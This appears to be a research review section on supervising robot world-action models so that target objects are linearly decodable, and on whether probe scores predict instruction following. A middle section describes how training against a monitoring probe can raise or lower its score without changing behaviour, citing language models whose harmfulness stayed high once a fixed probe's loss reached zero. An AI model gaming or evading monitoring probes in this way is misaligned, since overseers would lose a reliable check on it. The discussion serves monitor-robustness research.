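Ji and colleagues present LDS as a challenge to the view that encoded target information doesn't contribute to behaviour. Their evidence counts against the strong form of that view, but it doesn't show that a high probe score means a robot will follow instructions.

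OpenWAM provides a counterexample. Its text encoder is frozen, so a probe on the encoder's output would score the same before and after LDS, even though the robot's behaviour changed a great deal. The near-perfect word probes of Jiang and colleagues are therefore compatible with everything Ji and colleagues found. Decodability at the image patches, however, did change along with behaviour.

The probe score predicts success only loosely. Ji and colleagues compared probe scores with outcomes for 36 instructions in 15 scenes, using OpenWAM before and after training on competing demonstrations. After allowing for the difference between the two models, an increase of one standard deviation in the probe score multiplied the odds of success by 2.96, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 8.6. Within each model, the correlation between probe score and success was about 0.3 and not statistically significant.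 The share of attention on the words that distinguish one instruction from another had almost no correlation with success (−0.01).

It is also unclear whether linearity matters. LDS teaches the model where the requested object is, and that information might help in any format. *MaskWAM* (2026) trained a WAM to predict object masks in future frames, and success on LIBERO rose from 97.3% to 98.4%. *DobotTrack* (2026), on a robot that follows people, reports that training on masks and boxes around the person worked better than training on movements alone or predicting the visual features of future frames. Neither paper tests counterfactual instructions, but both suggest that target supervision can help without a linear probe in the loss.

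An ablation could settle this by training one model with the linear head, another with a nonlinear head on the same labels, and a third with a linear head that only separates objects from background. If the first two followed instructions equally well, the benefit would come from grounding. If the first did clearly better than the second, linear decodability would have some effect of its own. Ji and colleagues didn't run these comparisons, so it is safer to conclude that training for grounding works, and that a linear probe on the image patches is one good way to do it.

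LingBot-VA offers another test. If a patch probe could find the requested object in the Object suite after LDS, but the arm still almost never went to it, that would show that being able to decode the object's location from the patches isn't enough for control.

### When the probe becomes the target

Before LDS, a high score on the patch probe was informative because the model hadn't been trained to produce one. Once the score is part of the loss, training will raise it in whatever way is easiest. For example, the model could write a marker along a direction that the later layers ignore, which would raise the score without changing the arm's behaviour. Ji and colleagues had to run the robots to show that LDS did better than this.

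Experiments on language models show that a probe's score can improve much more than behaviour does. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training models to lower the score of a probe for harmful content. When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmfulness fell substantially. New probes fitted afterwards still distinguished harmful from harmless text about as well as before. LDS resembles the second procedure because its heads learn alongside the model.

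A fixed probe doesn't always fail in this way. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the original probe kept working after the model was trained on preferences between pairs of answers, but lost some of its accuracy when its score was used as a penalty in ordinary fine-tuning.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, propose five increasingly independent checks after such training: reuse the old probe, refit a linear one, fit a nonlinear one, read another layer, and use another model. The result can depend heavily on the check. In one image classifier, they used a method called LEACE to remove linearly readable information about the background. A refitted linear probe then scored 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98.

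These studies mostly try to remove or suppress a concept, and a new probe can then find a concept that the old one misses. LDS instead tries to add a concept, so a new probe on the same image patches will find the marker that training put there, whether or not the robot uses it. Probing a later block doesn't help much, because the residual stream carries the marker forward.

A held-out probe for LDS should therefore read tokens that the heads did not read. The best candidates are the action tokens early in refinement, before they contain a nearly finished movement. If the requested object became easier to decode there, the marker would have travelled at least part of the way from the picture to the arm. The probe should also use scenes and kinds of description that LDS never saw, such as "the leftmost cup" if the training labels used only names. Researchers would have to avoid using its score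 to make training decisions, because choosing the version with the best score makes the probe a target again, though more slowly than training on it directly.

### Where the evidence stops

The causal experiments cover one OpenWAM checkpoint, one LDS run and scenes with two candidates, mostly with one trial per scene. Ji and colleagues limit their account mainly to WAMs built on the Wan video generators. *OpenWAM* (2026) provides three architecture families with a shared trainer and evaluation protocol, so it should be feasible to test whether the account depends on the architecture.

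Some VLAs can't use LDS in its present form. In OpenVLA, image patches can't attend to the instruction, so the head would have to read word or action tokens instead. In π0.5, patches can attend to the instruction, so LDS could work unchanged.

LDS also needs a goal that someone can outline in the picture, such as the objects and destinations that Ji and colleagues supervised. "Open the drawer" and "close the drawer" have the same mask, so the head would not learn the difference. "Do not pick up the milk" might have no target region, and an ordered pair of objects would need more than one map. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where exact masks need no manual labeling. For the real puzzle task, software proposed the masks, and people had to review 545 of 1,034 clips.
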